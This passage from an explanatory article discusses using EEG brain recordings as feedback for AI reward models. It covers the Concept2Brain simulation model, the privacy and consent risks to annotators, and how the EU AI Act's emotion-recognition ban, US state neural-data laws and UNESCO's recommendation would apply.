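The model first uses CLIP, an OpenAI system that turns pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers. A second network converts the picture's list into a compact code for EEG, and a third expands the code into a full recording for one of 88 simulated viewers. On photographs held back from training, the correlation between predicted and real responses was above 0.6 for most pictures. One picture, which was erotic, had a correlation of −0.2, and Santos-Mayo and colleagues suspect that CLIP's safety measures had distorted its representation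 of the picture.

The predictions also contain a little information about emotion. Across 1,078 new pictures, the predicted late positive potential had a correlation of 0.23 with people's ratings of how arousing the pictures were, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the ratings. The predictions resemble an average over many repetitions and lack the variability of single trials, so a decoder that works on them might fail on a real recording. Since all the training data came from pictures, the researchers advise particular caution with responses to text.

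A model like this could help researchers plan experiments, or give a decoder some practice before it sees scarce real data. It could also extend a small dataset to new outputs, as a learned neural reward model does. But it adds no new judgement. If $T$ is the text or picture, $J$ is a person's judgement of it and $\hat{E} = g(T)$ is the predicted recording, then

$$I(J;\hat{E} \mid T) = 0$$

because anyone who has $T$ can calculate $\hat{E}$. The same is true of predicted gaze. Such predictions can still help a reward model in practice, by bringing in what another model learned from other people's recordings.

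Simulating particular viewers doesn't remove this limit. Suppose a viewer reacted warmly to photographs of dogs during the recordings, and her own dog has since died. Her simulation would still react warmly to the next dog photograph, and only a new recording would show the change.

### What a recording reveals, and whether people can hold it back

Unlike a click, an EEG recording contains much more than the judgment the annotator agreed to give. Doctors use EEG to look for signs of epilepsy, and it also shows when someone is drowsy. Concept2Brain provides evidence that the recordings are also distinctive to each person. Each of its 88 simulated viewers had an average response closer to that of the real person it was based on than to those of the other 87 people. Removing names from a dataset may therefore not make it anonymous.

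Future decoders could extract information from stored recordings that today's cannot. Gherman and Zander's decoder failed to tell moral agreement from disagreement. If a better one succeeded, the recordings would reveal the political opinions of people who had consented before this was possible. A consent form could limit this by naming the states that a company may decode and setting a date for deleting the raw data.

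Annotators also have little control over individual reactions. Someone who gives ratings can skip a question or choose a polite answer, but a brain response begins before the person has decided whether to share it. Annotators can look away, clench their jaw to spoil the signal or take off the cap, but paid workers may fear losing their jobs if they do. It would help to let them pause the recording and delete the last few minutes before it leaves the room. Deleting data takes time and makes the remaining sample less representative, so companies would have to accept losing some labels if they want consent to be meaningful.

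### Laws on emotion and neural data

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act has banned a practice close to neural feedback, the sale or use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The ban exempts systems intended for medical or safety reasons, but it applies even when people consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* says it is unclear how developers could work within this rule.

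Whether the ban covers an annotator in an EEG cap depends partly on what the decoder detects. The Act's introductory text lists surprise, satisfaction and amusement as emotions but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. A decoder that estimates whether someone is satisfied with a picture appears to fall within the ban. It is easier to argue that the ban doesn't cover a decoder that detects only whether the annotator noticed an error, although it may be hard to show that such a decoder isn't detecting surprise.

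The prohibition probably applies whether or not the annotator is an employee. In non-binding guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, including virtual workplaces and self-employed people working for an organisation. It interprets "safety" narrowly, as the protection of life and health, so a developer could hardly claim the safety exception by arguing that the recordings make a chatbot safer.

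The Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research and development, as well as most research and testing before a product reaches the market. A university experiment would probably be exempt. A company that routinely used a finished decoder on paid staff to improve a commercial chatbot would have a much weaker claim to exemption, since the Act also covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. No court seems to have ruled on such a case.

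In the United States, at least four states have passed laws on neural data, and they would treat the same annotator differently. Colorado added neural data to its privacy law in 2024, but only where a company uses or intends to use the data to identify someone. California's rules took effect in January 2025 and let people limit some uses of the data. Montana's extension of its genetic privacy law took effect in October 2025, and Connecticut's law in July 2026. California's privacy law covers employees and contractors, while Colorado's and Connecticut's exclude people acting in the course of their employment. California's definition of neural data excludes information inferred from non-neural sources, so a preference that a company predicts from mouse movements doesn't count, even if the prediction is more accurate than one from EEG.

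UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It warns against using neurotechnology to profile employees or monitor their productivity, and calls for explicit consent and transparency. It is not binding, so its effect depends on whether governments write it into their laws.

These rules leave gaps outside work. Zander warns that social networks could exploit unconscious reactions, and the Foresight Institute's summary of his interview adds that regulation alone is unlikely to be enough. The EU's workplace ban would not cover someone scrolling at home in a headset, although another part of Article 5 prohibits manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. The headset could provide some of the missing protection by decoding the signal itself, sending only an agreed score and erasing the recording. The platform would then have no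 raw EEG to search for political opinions later. It could still learn which posts provoke a reaction, so the user would also need a way to see the scores and switch them off.
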